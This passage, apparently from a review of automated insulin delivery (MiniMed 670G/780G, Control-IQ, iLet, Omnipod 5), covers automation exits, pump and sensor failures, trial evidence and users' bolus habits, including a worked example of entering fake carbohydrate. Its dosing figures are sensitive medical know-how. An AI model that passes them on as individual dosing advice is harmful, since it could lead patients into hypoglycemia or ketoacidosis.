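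*Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* found a similar decline among 71 children, from a higher starting point. Their average time in Auto Mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months. Six children had stopped using it by then, and four more stopped later. Adults did no better than the American children. *Closed-loop systems* cites a study in which 33% had stopped by 12 months, mainly because of sensor alerts, calibration work and excess alarms. *The Psychological Implications* also cites a finding that 31% of a diverse group of adults never turned the automation on.

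Results were better in the largest dataset, where 51,254 users spent an average of 70.3% of the time in Auto Mode (HealthDay, 2020). But Medtronic funded that analysis, and it covered only people with at least a week of sensor data in Auto Mode and another week outside it. It therefore excluded anyone who never started Auto Mode or gave it up within days.

Good training seems to have helped. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children who moved to the 670G straight from injections had 8.4 exits a week in the first two weeks and 4.2 a week in the third month. In *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, nobody dropped out, and Auto Mode use was 85.6% after a year. The program also selected its patients, so training may not fully explain these results. The 670G could work well for families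 with the time and help it required, but many families had neither.

### What later designs changed

Medtronic designed the 780G's algorithm partly to reduce these exits. It added automatic correction boluses, which can bring down the long periods of high glucose that used to end automation, and extended Safe Basal from 90 minutes to four hours. Carlson, Sherr and colleagues tested the new design in 157 adolescents and adults in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2022). On average, participants spent 94.9% of the time in closed loop and left it 1.2 times a week.

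The three most common causes of exits from automation were users turning it off (0.3 times a week), Safe Basal timing out because of a missing calibration (also 0.3), and an expired sensor (0.2). High glucose was no longer among them. About a quarter of all exits still happened at night.

The drop from 5.8 exits to 1.2 probably overstates the improvement, because Carlson and colleagues studied older people than Forlenza and colleagues did. More than half of Carlson's participants (82 of 157) were already using a hybrid closed loop when they enrolled, so the study probably included few people who had tried automation and hated it. The FLAIR trial, which tested the 670G against its successor in adolescents and young adults, provides a fairer comparison. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the newer system produced fewer alerts in that trial.

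Experience outside trials also suggests that the improvement is real. *Glycemic Control, Basal/Bolus Distribution, BMI and Meal Management in Children and Adolescents* followed 83 young people on the 780G. At six months, they spent an average of 92.9% of their time in automatic mode, and none had dropped out. This age group had struggled with the 670G. According to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, median use in large real-world datasets was above 80% for the 780G, Control-IQ, Diabeloop's DBLG1 and do-it-yourself Loop.

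Insulet went further and removed all forced exits from automated mode in the Omnipod 5. This makes statistics on "time in automated mode" harder to compare, because a pump in the Limited state still counts as automated. A user could record 100% time in automated mode on a night when the pump made no adjustments for hours.

### Failures the algorithm cannot repair

An insulin pump pushes insulin through an infusion set, usually a thin tube ending in a small cannula under the skin. If the cannula kinks or clogs, glucose rises and the algorithm increases the dose, but the extra insulin is blocked too. Medtronic clamped the cannula on 32 of its 780G pumps to measure how long the alarm takes to sound. During a 10-unit bolus at standard speed, it typically sounded in under two minutes. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, it typically took about three hours, and just over four in the slowest case.

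The delay is long because the alarm depends on how much insulin has failed to come out, about 3 units at that rate. A small child on 0.2 units an hour might wait 15 hours or more for the alarm, unless a bolus set it off sooner. At the pump's lowest rate, 0.025 units an hour, the typical delay was almost 175 hours, or more than a week.

A cannula that has slipped out of the skin may never trigger this alarm, because the insulin flows freely onto the skin or the adhesive. The pump also counts the leaked insulin as delivered, so it may give less correction insulin even after the user puts in a new set.

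Pumps use only fast-acting insulin, so a person whose supply stops has no long-acting dose to fall back on. Within hours, the body can start producing dangerous amounts of ketones, a condition called diabetic ketoacidosis that can be fatal. A high glucose reading alone doesn't show whether ketones are building up. ADCES therefore advises users of every pump to check ketones and replace the infusion set if unexplained high glucose persists, for example above 300 mg/dL for more than two hours. If the set has failed, a correction dose through it won't work, and the user may need to inject insulin with a syringe or pen. On the 780G, that injection is a reason to keep SmartGuard off for a while.

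Well-supported families also have these problems. In *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, four blocked infusion sets caused high glucose that required a phone call to the diabetes team. None of the children developed ketoacidosis or went to the hospital.

A wrong sensor reading can be more dangerous than a missing one, because the automation keeps running on it. Acetaminophen (paracetamol), a common painkiller, can falsely raise readings from two of the sensors that work with the 780G. With a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, a reading that is 100 mg/dL too high would add two unneeded units of insulin to the calculated dose. Medtronic advises setting the temporary target of 150 mg/dL for up to eight hours after taking the drug and calculating boluses from fingerstick readings. These precautions depend on the user checking whether a medicine,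 such as a cold remedy, contains acetaminophen, because the pump can't detect that they have taken it.

Falsely low readings can cause trouble too. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a case report on a child, describes how pressure on a sensor can produce a false low. The system suspends insulin, glucose climbs, and a caregiver has to step in. The best defense is to check with a meter when a reading doesn't match how the patient feels. Medtronic warns that such mismatches are common in the first 12 hours of a new sensor. A sleeping child can't report symptoms, so a parent has to decide whether an alarm justifies a fingerstick.

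Users need backup insulin because an automated system can't deliver insulin through a broken pump. The iLet shows total daily insulin, basal insulin and meal doses, and ADCES suggests using these figures to plan injections if the pump stops. For example, if it shows 20 units of basal insulin a day and about 6 units for breakfast, a clinician could use those figures as a starting point for injection doses. The user still needs to have long-acting insulin, something to inject it with, and instructions before a pump or sensor fails.

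### Do users lose their manual skills?

People who rarely calculate a dose may plausibly get worse at it, but the evidence is thin. Neither Forlenza and colleagues nor Carlson and colleagues tested whether participants could still work out a bolus or manage a failed pump by hand. Their trials would have been poorly suited to detecting a decline anyway, because each lasted about three months and participants in the 780G trial had lived with diabetes for an average of 22.6 years, so their habits were well established.

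Worse glucose control in manual mode could come from losing the algorithm's help, even if users' dosing skills had not faded. In the Medtronic data that HealthDay reported, time in range was 60.9% with Auto Mode off and 69.9% with it on, but that difference does not prove skill loss. A test for skill loss would have to compare long-term users of automation with similar people who had kept dosing by hand, with both groups working without the algorithm.

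The risk probably varies by design. Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 users still count carbohydrates and see a suggested dose several times a day, although the calculator does the arithmetic. More reliable automation also gives users less practice at taking over. A 670G user who left Auto Mode nearly six times a week practiced often, while a 780G user may go most of a week without any practice.

iLet users get the least practice, since they neither count grams nor see a ratio or correction factor. Those who spent years on injections first have old knowledge to fall back on. A person who started on an iLet soon after diagnosis may never have learned to calculate a dose, and could face that task for the first time when the 72 hours run out.

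## Do patients do better when the algorithm controls insulin?

In randomized trials, automated insulin delivery gives people with type 1 diabetes roughly two to three more hours a day in the target glucose range. Trials have not shown that it prevents the most dangerous episodes of low blood sugar. They also have not shown whether patients benefit from having less say over their doses.

### One pump, with automation on and off

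*Efficacy and safety of automated insulin delivery in children aged 2–6 years* (Battelino, Kuusela and colleagues, 2025) reports the LENNY trial, which compared two modes of the MiniMed 780G insulin pump. At 12 hospitals in Finland, Italy, Slovenia and the UK, 98 children used automated mode for 12 weeks and manual mode for 12 weeks, in random order, with a two-week gap. In manual mode, the pump still suspended insulin before predicted low blood glucose, so the trial mainly measured the benefit of letting the algorithm give more insulin.

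On average, patients' glucose was in the target range 68.3% of the time in automated mode and 58.3% in manual mode. The adjusted difference was 9.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 11.7), or about 143 minutes a day. HbA1c was 7.00% after automated mode and 7.61% after manual mode.

The children who were doing worst probably gained the most. The standard deviation of time in range was 12.5 percentage points in manual mode and 6.9 in automated mode. If the values followed a bell curve, about the lowest sixth of them were below 46% in manual mode and below 61% in automated mode.

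Medtronic funded the trial, and families knew which mode they were using. The results may not apply to the smallest children, because the trial enrolled only children who needed at least 6 units of insulin a day. Still, each child served as their own comparison on the same pump, which is true of few trials of these systems.

### Control-IQ and the iLet

The first large Control-IQ trial compared the system with a sensor-augmented pump, which displays sensor readings but leaves dosing to the user. All 168 participants, aged 14 and over, completed the six-month trial. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the Control-IQ group and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) summarizes this trial and a second one in children.

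The 2025 review *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomized trials of Control-IQ. The 2026 review *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* covers randomized trials of various systems in children and adolescents and finds the largest benefit in the youngest.

The iLet takes most dosing decisions away from the user. Its main trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, followed 440 participants, including 165 children and teenagers, for 13 weeks. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch conference report, describes three groups. Two used the iLet, and one of these included only adults and used a different insulin. The third kept its usual method of insulin delivery and received a Dexcom sensor. HbA1c fell by half a point more on the iLet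 than with usual care. Among adults, 43% of those using the iLet with standard rapid-acting insulin lowered their HbA1c by at least half a point, compared with 17% of those receiving usual care.

| Evidence | Compared with | Extra time in range | HbA1c difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ, age 14 and over | Sensor-augmented pump | 11 points (158 minutes a day) | −0.3 points |
| Control-IQ, ages 6 to 13 | Sensor-augmented pump | 11 points (158 minutes) | −0.4 points |
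| Seven Control-IQ trials, pooled | Standard therapy | 11.75 points (169 minutes) | −0.38 points |
| Pediatric trials, several systems | Insulin without automation | 9 to 12 points (130 to 173 minutes) | −0.3 to −0.5 points |
| iLet trials, pooled | Standard care | 0.58 standard deviations | −0.50 standard deviations |

The last row comes from *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* (2025), a meta-analysis that reports effects in standard deviations. Its 0.50 is half a standard deviation of HbA1c, and the match with the half-point drop in the main trial is a coincidence. If the standard deviation of time in range between patients were 15 percentage points, the pooled gain of 0.58 would be about 9 points, or two hours a day.

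Results from ordinary use look similar. Among 9,010 Control-IQ users, Breton and Kovatchev found that median time in range rose from 63.6% to 73.6% over a year. The analysis had no control group, but it suggests that the benefit can last longer than most trials do.

### Type 2 diabetes

People with type 2 diabetes usually still make some insulin but respond to it poorly, and some also need to take it. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 randomized trials with 786 participants. Automated delivery increased time in the target glucose range by 22.1 percentage points, or 319 minutes a day.

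That is about twice the gain in type 1 diabetes, but the two figures are not comparable. Ali and colleagues mainly used a narrower range, 100 to 180 mg/dL, and used other ranges when a trial had not reported that one. Five of the ten trials took place in hospitals, where staff managed the equipment, and one lasted only 24 hours. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* reported a gain of 15.1 points (217 minutes) in 26 people on dialysis.

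Only three of the ten trials tested commercial hybrid systems. When Ali and colleagues left out two of these, including the largest trial in the analysis, the pooled gain rose to 358 minutes a day. People using a hybrid system at home can therefore expect a smaller gain than the overall pooled figure. The pooled HbA1c reduction of 0.8 points comes from just three trials, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 1.48.

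Adverse events were 61% more common with automation, and most involved the devices. The data on serious adverse events are too sparse to support Ali and colleagues' conclusion that these did not increase. The best estimate for serious events was also 61% higher, with an interval from 17% lower to about three times as high. For severe hypoglycemia, the odds ratio was 2.13, with an interval from 0.22 to 20.83, so the pooled trials provide almost no information about that risk.

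The newest evidence concerns twiist, an automated insulin delivery system. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that the FDA cleared it for adults with insulin-treated type 2 diabetes in October 2026, and that three other systems already had clearance. In twiist's 13-week pivotal trial of 307 adults, HbA1c fell by 0.7 points and time in range rose from 57% to 73%, a gain of 230 minutes a day. No participants had severe hypoglycemia.

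These figures compare the same people before and after they started twiist, which is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison. People often join a trial when their glucose is unusually high, and some would improve without the device. The training and attention they get in the trial can also help. *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes* (2026) describes ADAPT, a type 1 trial in which HbA1c fell by 0.2 points even in the group that used injections and a sensor. A similar drop would account for more than a quarter of the improvement with twiist.

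### Severe lows and ketoacidosis

Severe hypoglycemia is low blood sugar that leaves a person needing someone else's help. The American Diabetes Association (ADA) and its European counterpart, EASD, reviewed the evidence in a 2025 consultation draft of *The management of type 1 diabetes in adults* (2026). They found that automation reduces milder lows, but neither randomized trials nor studies of ordinary use have generally shown fewer severe ones. They suggest the studies may have been too small, enrolled unsuitable participants or missed some episodes.

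The study's small size alone could explain the result. In *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, people using a MiniMed 670G or 770G had 1.82 severe episodes per 100 patient-years, which is about one episode among 129 people followed for six months.

LENNY had no severe episodes, but 98 children spending 12 weeks in automated mode add up to only 22.6 patient-years. By a common rule of thumb, in which the upper limit is three divided by the observation time, the true rate could still be as high as 13 episodes per 100 patient-years.

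Suppose automation halves the rate, from 2 episodes per 100 patient-years to 1. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level would need approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 + 0.01) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,350 patient-years in each group.

That is about a hundred times the observation time LENNY had in each mode.

Severe hypoglycemia is still common among people who use automated insulin delivery (AID). In a survey of adults with type 1 diabetes that ADA and EASD cite, 16.6% of AID users reported at least one episode in the past year, compared with 20% of all respondents. The survey did not establish when people had started AID, so some of these episodes may have happened before they started using it.

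How much automated insulin reduces milder lows depends heavily on the treatment it is compared with. Among people with an HbA1c of 8% or lower, the 670G and 770G cut time below 70 mg/dL by 4.8 percentage points (69 minutes a day) compared with injections. Control-IQ cut it by 0.9 points (13 minutes) compared with a sensor-augmented pump. Breton and Kovatchev found no reduction among the users they followed, whose median time below 70 stayed at about 1%. Nearly all of these users had switched from Tandem software that already suspended insulin before lows.

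Automation also changes how users should treat low blood sugar. The standard advice is to take about 15 grams of glucose, but ADA and EASD suggest that 5 to 10 grams may be enough with automated insulin delivery, because the pump should already have reduced or stopped basal insulin. Eating too much can also prompt the algorithm to give more insulin.

The evidence on ketoacidosis is even thinner. The one case in LENNY occurred in automated mode and was among nine serious adverse events, five in automated mode, two in manual mode and two outside the comparison periods. The investigators judged all nine unrelated to the device or the study procedures. One case can't show whether automation changes the risk. A better average glucose doesn't guarantee fewer cases either, because an algorithm can't deliver insulin through a blocked cannula.

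### Sleep, distress and quality of life

ADA and EASD write that quality of life often improves with automated insulin delivery. Researchers have measured quality of life less carefully than glucose, and *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* lists better measurement of the burden on families as a priority for future trials.

Nighttime glucose is a poor substitute for asking people how they sleep. Breton and Kovatchev found that Control-IQ users with type 1 diabetes had a median time in range above 90% between 4 and 7 a.m., but a family could have that result and still wake up for alarms. Time in range also doesn't measure whether a parent worries less about low glucose or finds the equipment exhausting, and both may be true.

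Automation does not seem to restore the ability to feel when blood sugar is low. In the survey that ADA and EASD cite, about 30% of respondents had impaired awareness of hypoglycemia, whether or not they used AID. These people may feel no warning symptoms, so they are badly placed to take over when automation stops.

The pediatric review also finds that automation does not preserve the insulin-producing cells that some children still have after diagnosis. Preliminary randomized evidence suggests that automation may support more typical brain development in adolescents, but this finding needs replication.

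### Is less user control better?

*Toward fully algorithmic care*, an opinion paper, argues that clinicians should make fewer routine manual changes to basal rates, carbohydrate ratios and correction factors when an AID system is working well. Its evidence includes the first Control-IQ trial and ADAPT, in which HbA1c fell by 1.4 points with automated delivery.

The Control-IQ trial can't show that programmed basal rates and correction factors no longer need attention, because the algorithm that increased participants' time in their target glucose range still relies on those settings.

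Comparing designs would be more informative. If taking control away from users improved results, the iLet should outperform systems that leave users more control. Its HbA1c advantage of 0.5 points is slightly larger than the pooled 0.38 for Control-IQ, but differences between the participants could easily explain this. Breton and Kovatchev saw larger improvements in people who started with less time in range, so a trial that enrolls such people may show a larger benefit for any system.

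The iLet trial's comparison group also makes its result harder to interpret, because 31% of all participants were already using a hybrid closed loop when they enrolled. If those people gained nothing from the iLet, the other 69% must have gained about 0.7 points on average for the overall gain to be 0.5. A direct comparison between the iLet and a hybrid system with more user controls would be much more useful than either number.

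LENNY avoids most of these problems by using one pump, but it doesn't isolate the effect of caregivers' authority either. Switching the 780G to automated mode starts the algorithm and also stops caregivers from changing the suggested bolus, so the 143 minutes are the combined effect of both changes. Letting caregivers adjust the bolus in automated mode might have increased the benefit or reduced it.

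Some of the benefit comes at times when nobody would have been adjusting insulin. Breton and Kovatchev found that most of the improvement in type 1 diabetes came at night, when the algorithm is usually acting for a sleeping patient rather than overruling one who is awake. This can't be the whole explanation, because gains were similar by day and by night in the pooled Control-IQ trials.

A proper test of whether users should be able to change a dose would give everyone the same pump, sensor and algorithm and randomize only that permission. Half the participants could raise or lower a suggested bolus, and the other half could only accept or decline it. None of these trials did that, so although they are good evidence for using automation, they provide almost no evidence for preventing users from changing doses.

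### Who is missing from the trials, and what guidelines recommend

Many trials lose people before randomization. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* (2018) screened 114 people and randomized 86. Nine did not meet the entry criteria, and three withdrew before the run-in, a preliminary period before randomization. Another 15 did not complete the run-in, and one left afterward for non-compliance. No one withdrew after randomization, but the run-in had already removed the people most likely to leave.

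Breton and Kovatchev's study of ordinary use has a similar gap. It included only people with 12 consecutive months of Control-IQ data, which leaves out anyone who stopped using the system sooner. The iLet trial was relatively diverse, with almost one in four participants identifying as non-white, but 88% already used a glucose sensor.

Guidelines now support automated insulin delivery (AID) for a much wider range of patients than those who complete a trial's run-in period. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2025) reports that the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards no longer recommend that patients meet treatment prerequisites before starting a pump or AID. *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes* (2026) describes AID as the preferred method, which clinicians should offer to most people with type 1 and type 2 diabetes.

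This policy is reasonable, since the people who struggle most with manual dosing may have the most to gain. But the evidence is weaker for people who would have dropped out of a trial, and the 670G's record in ordinary clinics is a reason not to assume that they will keep using the device.

ADA and EASD's consultation draft calls automated insulin delivery "the optimal method of insulin delivery if used consistently". They had published the final report by October 2026. Its abstract, reproduced in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *The Management of Type 1 Diabetes in Adults* (2026), particularly emphasizes new technologies.

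In the draft, ADA and EASD recommend choosing a system to suit the individual and do not favor designs with fewer user controls. They want users and clinicians to know which settings affect the algorithm, and they ask clinicians to respect the choices of people who use do-it-yourself systems. An earlier position statement from the two associations' technology group, *Challenges in and opportunities for individualizing diabetes technology*, also rejects a single approach for everyone and notes that access is uneven.

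In November, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) issued its first guidelines for adults with type 1 diabetes. They recommend several insulin injections a day, with doses adjusted to blood glucose. WHO wrote them for every setting, including humanitarian emergencies, and accepts urine tests where blood glucose testing is unavailable. An AID system needs a steady supply of sensors and pump parts, but many people with type 1 diabetes still cannot get affordable, good-quality insulin.

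## What happens when users override, trick or ignore the insulin algorithm?

People who use automated insulin delivery depart from the algorithm's plan in four main ways. They change the doses the pump suggests, enter carbohydrate they don't intend to eat so that the pump gives more insulin, switch the automation off, or give no boluses and leave everything to the algorithm. Most of the evidence on these habits comes from pump records, which almost never include the user's reasons.

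### How common is each?

Users accept most suggested doses. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*, DeSalvo, Linde and colleagues (2026) studied 74 children and teenagers who started the Omnipod 5 within 90 days of diagnosis. The median user changed 2% to 4% of the doses the bolus calculator suggested, depending on age group. At 4.7 boluses a day, 3% is about one dose a week. But a quarter of the teenagers changed at least 19%, or roughly six a week.

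These figures don't separate increases from decreases, and newly trained families may follow instructions more closely than people who have had diabetes for 20 years. In *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator*, an earlier test without automation, 25 people gave about 90% of their boluses exactly as the calculator advised.

Nobody appears to have counted false carbohydrate entries. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Fake Carbs Practice With AID System*, the registry entry for a trial in Athens, calls the practice "widely used" but gives no figure. A pump stores an invented 30 grams just as it stores a real snack, so any count of meal boluses may include some for meals that never happened.

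People seldom switch off the newer systems. In *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* (Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues, 2022), 4,120 users spent 94% of the time in automated mode. Users triggered 0.5 exits a week, and the pump triggered 0.4. On the Omnipod 5, the median time in automated mode was 97% in the study by DeSalvo and colleagues and 98% after a year in *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control*. Both Omnipod figures may include hours in the Limited state, when the pump does not adjust insulin to glucose. DeSalvo and colleagues excluded anyone who had used only manual mode.

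Polin, in *What Happens When People Don’t Bolus for Extended Periods of Time*, examined the records of 291,769 Control-IQ users from 2020 to 2023. About one in ten had gone a week or more without bolusing, though the definition of not bolusing seems to have allowed one manual bolus a day. Only 102 people had kept this up for six months.

Most people also ignore the optional features. The children and teenagers on the Omnipod 5 used its Activity feature, which reduces insulin for exercise, about 1% of the time, or 14 minutes a day. In Tandem's data on the first 40,320 users of Control-IQ+, few people regularly used temporary basal rates or extended boluses, which spread a dose over several hours. People with very low insulin needs, many of them young children, used these features most, but only 12% of that group used temporary basal rates and 26% used extended boluses at least once a week.

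### Fewer corrections after starting Control-IQ

The best evidence on how automation changes users' habits comes from Kovatchev, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Biobehavioral Changes Following Transition to Automated Insulin Delivery*. They followed 19,354 Americans with type 1 diabetes who updated their Tandem pumps from Basal-IQ, which only suspends insulin before a predicted low, to Control-IQ. The records covered the month before the update and the three months after.

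Users' own correction boluses fell by a third, from 2.7 to 1.8 a day. The drop came in the first month and lasted through the third. Their meal boluses stayed between 3.6 and 3.8 a day. On average, then, users left more of the corrections to Control-IQ but kept announcing meals, which it can't do for them.

The table groups people by their average glucose before the update, expressed as an estimated HbA1c. The "after" figures are from the third month.

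| Estimated HbA1c before | Own corrections a day | Meal boluses a day | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% or less | 3.1 → 2.5 | 3.8 → 4.1 | 80.6% → 83.6% |
| 6.9% to 7.4% | 2.8 → 1.9 | 3.7 → 3.8 | 65.9% → 74.4% |
| 7.4% to 8.0% | 2.6 → 1.6 | 3.6 → 3.6 | 51.8% → 66.2% |
| Over 8.0% | 2.4 → 1.3 | 3.2 → 2.9 | 32.5% → 54.1% |

The people with the highest glucose gave the fewest corrections at the start, then cut that number by almost half. They also gained the most time in range, though some would probably have improved anyway after a bad month. Kovatchev and colleagues suspect that some of these users had disengaged and were leaving the controller to manage their glucose. They suggest more training, or a review of the pump's settings, for people whose results are still poor soon after the change.

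Across the whole group, people who gave more boluses had more time in range. The correlation was 0.36 after adjustment for age, so the number of boluses accounted for about 13% of the variation between people. The correlation doesn't show that extra boluses help, because someone who doses seven times a day probably also counts carbohydrate more carefully and replaces a failing sensor sooner.

The stable average for meal boluses may hide a drop among children and teenagers. In the breakdown by age, children up to 12 averaged 4.8 meal boluses a day for the first two months on Control-IQ and 3.9 in the third. Teenagers aged 13 to 18 averaged 4.0 in the second month and 3.2 in the third. These drops could be an error in the table, and Kovatchev and colleagues don't comment on them.

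The study had no control group, and its participants were early adopters who already used a pump and sensor. Two of the four authors worked for Tandem, which supplied the data.

### When users skip boluses

Longer studies did find that children and teenagers gave fewer meal boluses over time. Coutant, Bismuth and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses*, followed 60 French children aged 6 to 12 as they moved from an ordinary pump with a sensor to Control-IQ. The share of days with at least one missed meal bolus rose from 12% before automation to 22% after 72 weeks on Control-IQ. The afternoon snack accounted for 42% of the missed boluses. One child missed a bolus on 1% of days and another on 84%.

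| Missed meal boluses that day | Time in range without automation | Time in range with Control-IQ day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 67.3% |
| One | 49.5% | 64.8% |
| Two or more | 45.4% | 62.3% |

With Control-IQ, the children spent more time in their target glucose range on days when they missed two boluses than on days without automation when they missed none. A missed bolus still reduced that time by about 2.5 percentage points, or 36 minutes a day. None of the children had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis while using Control-IQ.

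Coutant and colleagues suggest that the lighter burden of treatment may have led families to skip more boluses. The study can't confirm this, because every child went through the phases in the same order and was more than a year older by the end. Supervision clearly affected missed boluses too. The children missed almost none during the two-week trial run, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

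When the children gave every bolus but at least two were late or too weak, time in range was 58.6%, even lower than on days when they skipped two altogether. Coutant and colleagues point out that Control-IQ doesn't change the basal rate for an hour after a meal bolus, to avoid giving too much insulin. A child who boluses late therefore gets the meal insulin late and also loses an hour of automatic increases. But the comparison is partly circular, because the researchers counted a bolus as inadequate if glucose passed 200 mg/dL within an hour of it, so these days were bound to include time out of range.

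*Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* (Royston, Ware and colleagues, 2026) found a larger decline over four years in 48 young people who used the Cambridge algorithm, which is used in CamAPS FX, from soon after diagnosis. Their carbohydrate boluses fell from 5.5 to 3.7 a day, and from 58% to 34% of their insulin. The algorithm made up part of the difference with basal insulin, but time in range still fell from 81% to 65%.

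Some of that decline was unavoidable, since the body's own insulin production fades after diagnosis and puberty makes insulin less effective. Royston and colleagues also suspect that families underestimated carbohydrate or used ratios that had become too weak. They analyzed only the participants who had automation, so the study doesn't show whether teenagers without it skip as many boluses.

Estimates of the harm from a skipped bolus vary widely. *Impact of missed and late meal boluses on glycemic outcomes* reports that, among children on automated systems, each additional missed or late bolus per day was associated with 9.7 percentage points less time in range. That is almost four times the reduction Coutant and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the larger figure comes from comparing different children, and those who miss many boluses may also wear their sensors less or have less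 help at home. Coutant and colleagues mostly compared different days for the same child, which removes many of these differences.

When users give few boluses, their glucose control also depends on which system they use. Close Concerns' *Diabetes Care publishes study assessing glycemic outcomes with Control-IQ and Omnipod 5* describes a study of 202 young people who gave no more than three boluses a day. In a matched comparison, time in range was 55% on Control-IQ and 47% on the Omnipod 5, which gives no automatic correction boluses. The difference may not be entirely due to the algorithm, because before matching, the Control-IQ group spent 81% of the time in automated mode and the Omnipod group 62%. Few in either group reached 70% time in range.

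Coutant and colleagues also cite a study of 30 adults on Control-IQ at a single clinic. Ten of them gave almost no boluses themselves, and the pump delivered over 90% of their bolus insulin automatically. Over a year their time in range rose by 19 points and their HbA1c fell by 1.6 points. These results are a good reason not to refuse the device to people who skip boluses, but they don't show that skipping them is harmless. The researchers picked participants from past records and included only people who had used Control-IQ more than 90% of the time for a full year, which excluded anyone who had given up on it. The study had no comparison group without automation, and the same ten people might have done better with meal boluses.

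None of the ten patients had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis, but with only ten patient-years of data, the true rate could still be as high as 30 events per 100 patient-years (the 95% upper limit by the rule of three).

In Polin's data, days without boluses had a slightly higher median time in range than days with them, 62% against 57% to 60%. Polin, a Tandem employee, acknowledges that cause and effect may run the other way, because people give more corrections when their glucose is already high. People may also skip boluses on days when they eat little.

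### Entering food that nobody will eat

On the 780G, which doesn't let users increase a suggested dose, a false meal is the main way to get more insulin without leaving automated mode. Suppose a user's glucose is 240 mg/dL at four in the afternoon, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 50. Over the past hour the pump has delivered 2 units more than the usual background amount, and almost none of this has acted yet. The user sees 240 on the screen, decides the pump is being too timid, and enters 30 grams of carbohydrate. At a ratio of 10 grams per unit:

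30 g ÷ 10 g per unit = 3 units

| Insulin | Effect | Expected glucose |
|---|---|---|
| None so far | None | 240 mg/dL |
| 2 units the algorithm has already given | −100 | 140 mg/dL |
| 3 units for the false meal | −150 | −10 mg/dL |

(The 780G can adjust the total bolus for current glucose and insulin on board. The 3 units are the part meant for food.)

Glucose cannot fall to −10. In practice, the user's glucose would become dangerously low before all the insulin had acted. A real 30-gram snack would have raised glucose by about 150, offsetting the 3 units.

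The pump can respond to the falling glucose by stopping basal insulin. But at a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, it would have to stop delivery for three hours to withhold 3 units, and the bolus would have much of its effect before then. The most reliable remedy is for the user to eat the 30 grams of carbohydrate after all.

An algorithm can compensate for smaller errors. In *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm*, researchers deliberately gave 12 adults, supervised in a hotel, a meal bolus that was 30% too large, and glucose stayed at or above 70 mg/dL in ten of them. But they had all eaten a real meal, which offset most of the dose.

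False entries can also affect later doses. The 780G bases its basal rates and correction factor largely on insulin needs over the previous five to seven days, according to *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*. For someone who takes 40 units a day, one false meal entry a day that delivers 3 units would raise the daily total by 7.5% if nothing else changed. If the pump treats the increase as a real need, it may dose more aggressively and make lows more likely. If it instead cuts basal insulin by 3 units as glucose falls, the total stays the same and there may be little to adapt to. It is unknown which happens more often.

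Announcing a meal to the iLet without eating it would tend to make later meal doses too small. Suppose a lunch needs 8 units, and the iLet gives three quarters of that, 6 units, at the announcement and 2 as later corrections. A false lunch announcement also triggers 6 units, but with no food to cover, the device may add no corrections and record a total need of 6. Three quarters of 6 is 4.5, so the false announcement pulls the dose for real lunches down from 6 units toward 4.5.

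If an iLet user with a glucose target of 120 mg/dL announced a lunch they weren't eating, the iLet would deliver the insulin whether their glucose was 190 or 240. It would use the announcement to adjust later doses at 190 but not at 240, which is too far above target. ADCES warns iLet users that false announcements disrupt the system's adaptation and make hypoglycemia more likely. It gives 780G users a similar warning about hypoglycemia and adds that their glucose will vary more.

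The Athens trial should test whether entering false carbohydrate works. Its investigators plan to enroll 40 children and teenagers who use the 780G and already do this regularly. Half will continue for two weeks and then stop for two weeks, and the other half will stop first and then resume. A two-week period before each phase gives the algorithm time to adapt. Participants will log every false entry, and the main outcome is time in range.

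No results from the fake carbs trial appear to be public as of early December 2026. WhichTrial's *Fake Carbs Practice With AID System* gives a start date of June 2025 and an expected completion date of December 30, 2025. The registry copies still list the trial as recruiting, but that status may be out of date because DecenTrialz's *Fake Carbs Practice With AID System* shows the last update in September 2025.

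The investigators expect to find no benefit from entering false meals. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, clinical evidence already suggests this, yet the same entry describes the trial as the first structured evaluation of the practice. The investigators will also set every pump to its lowest target, 100 mg/dL, and its shortest active insulin time, two hours. These settings are sensible, but they may remove the reason many users started entering false meals. If so, a finding of no benefit would apply only to pumps already set to correct as strongly as they can.

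### Boost

CamAPS FX gives users a legitimate way to request more insulin. When a user switches on Boost, the algorithm increases delivery by about 35% for a period the user chooses. It continues to respond to the sensor, and Boost stops early if glucose reaches the target. The opposite mode, Ease-off, raises the target, reduces delivery, and stops insulin if glucose drops below 126 mg/dL.

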